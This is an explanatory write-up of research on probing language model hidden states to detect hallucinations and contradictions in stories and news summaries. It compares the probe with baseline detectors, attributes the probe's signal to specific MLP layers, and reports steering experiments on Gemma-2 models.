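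The table gives F1 scores for this probe and three alternatives, with Gemma-2-9B as the observer for the model-based ones.

| Detector | ContraTales |
|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | 0.75 |
| Words shared with the story | 0.66 |
| New names in the last sentence | 0.55 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.48 |

Lookback Lens did quite well on news summaries with invented details, scoring only 5 to 8 points below the hidden-state probe, but it came last on contradictions. This makes sense given what the lookback ratio measures, because a model reading about the haircut may attend to the story just as much as it would if the man had hair.

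The probe's score is less impressive than it looks, because flagging every story would give an F1 score of 0.67 if half the stories contain a contradiction. A larger observer, Gemma-2-27B, reached 0.84, so hidden states seem to contain information about the contradictions, at least in bigger models. The test does not rule out a signal in cross-layer agreement, because Lookback Lens does not measure it.

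O'Neill and colleagues then asked which parts of the network produce the probe's score. For each head and each MLP, they took the vector $u$ that it adds to the residual stream and the gradient $g$, which describes how the score responds to small changes in that stream. The contribution is

$$g \cdot u.$$

If $g$ is (0.5, −1) and an MLP adds (2, 0.5), its contribution is 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, which pushes the score towards "hallucinated". These contributions were averaged over the 100 texts with the highest scores in each dataset.

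For a probe at layer 10 of Gemma-2-9B, the signal came mostly from the MLPs in layers 7 and 8, which raised the score, and the MLP in layer 9, which lowered it. The pattern was the same for both sets of news summaries and for ContraTales. The contributions of attention heads fluctuated around zero, and the most important heads differed between datasets. The paper calls the three MLPs "late-layer", but they are late only relative to the probe, since they are in the first quarter of a 42-layer model.

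This is evidence against a stable group of attention heads that directly signals contradiction. Attention still matters, because an MLP cannot relate "haircut" to "bald" unless some head has already carried information about baldness forward. The attribution shows where the network turns that information into something the probe can read. Heads that supply the information could receive little attribution, particularly if different heads do so in different stories and their contributions average out.

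They also tested whether the probe's direction affects what a model writes. They added the direction to Gemma-2-2B's hidden state at layer 10 as the model began to summarise a news article, and GPT-4.1 judged the summaries. Steering strongly towards "hallucinated" gave a hallucination rate of 86%, and steering equally strongly the other way gave 35%. This large difference is better evidence of causal influence than any correlation.

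It is less certain what the direction represents, but it may partly separate new material from repeated material. The push that reduced hallucination also raised the rate of repetitive summaries to 84%, compared with under 5% for the opposite push. A similar probe, run on a million passages of ordinary text, gave its lowest scores to repetitive passages. Repeating a supported phrase leaves a summary few chances to introduce an error but does not make it a better summary.
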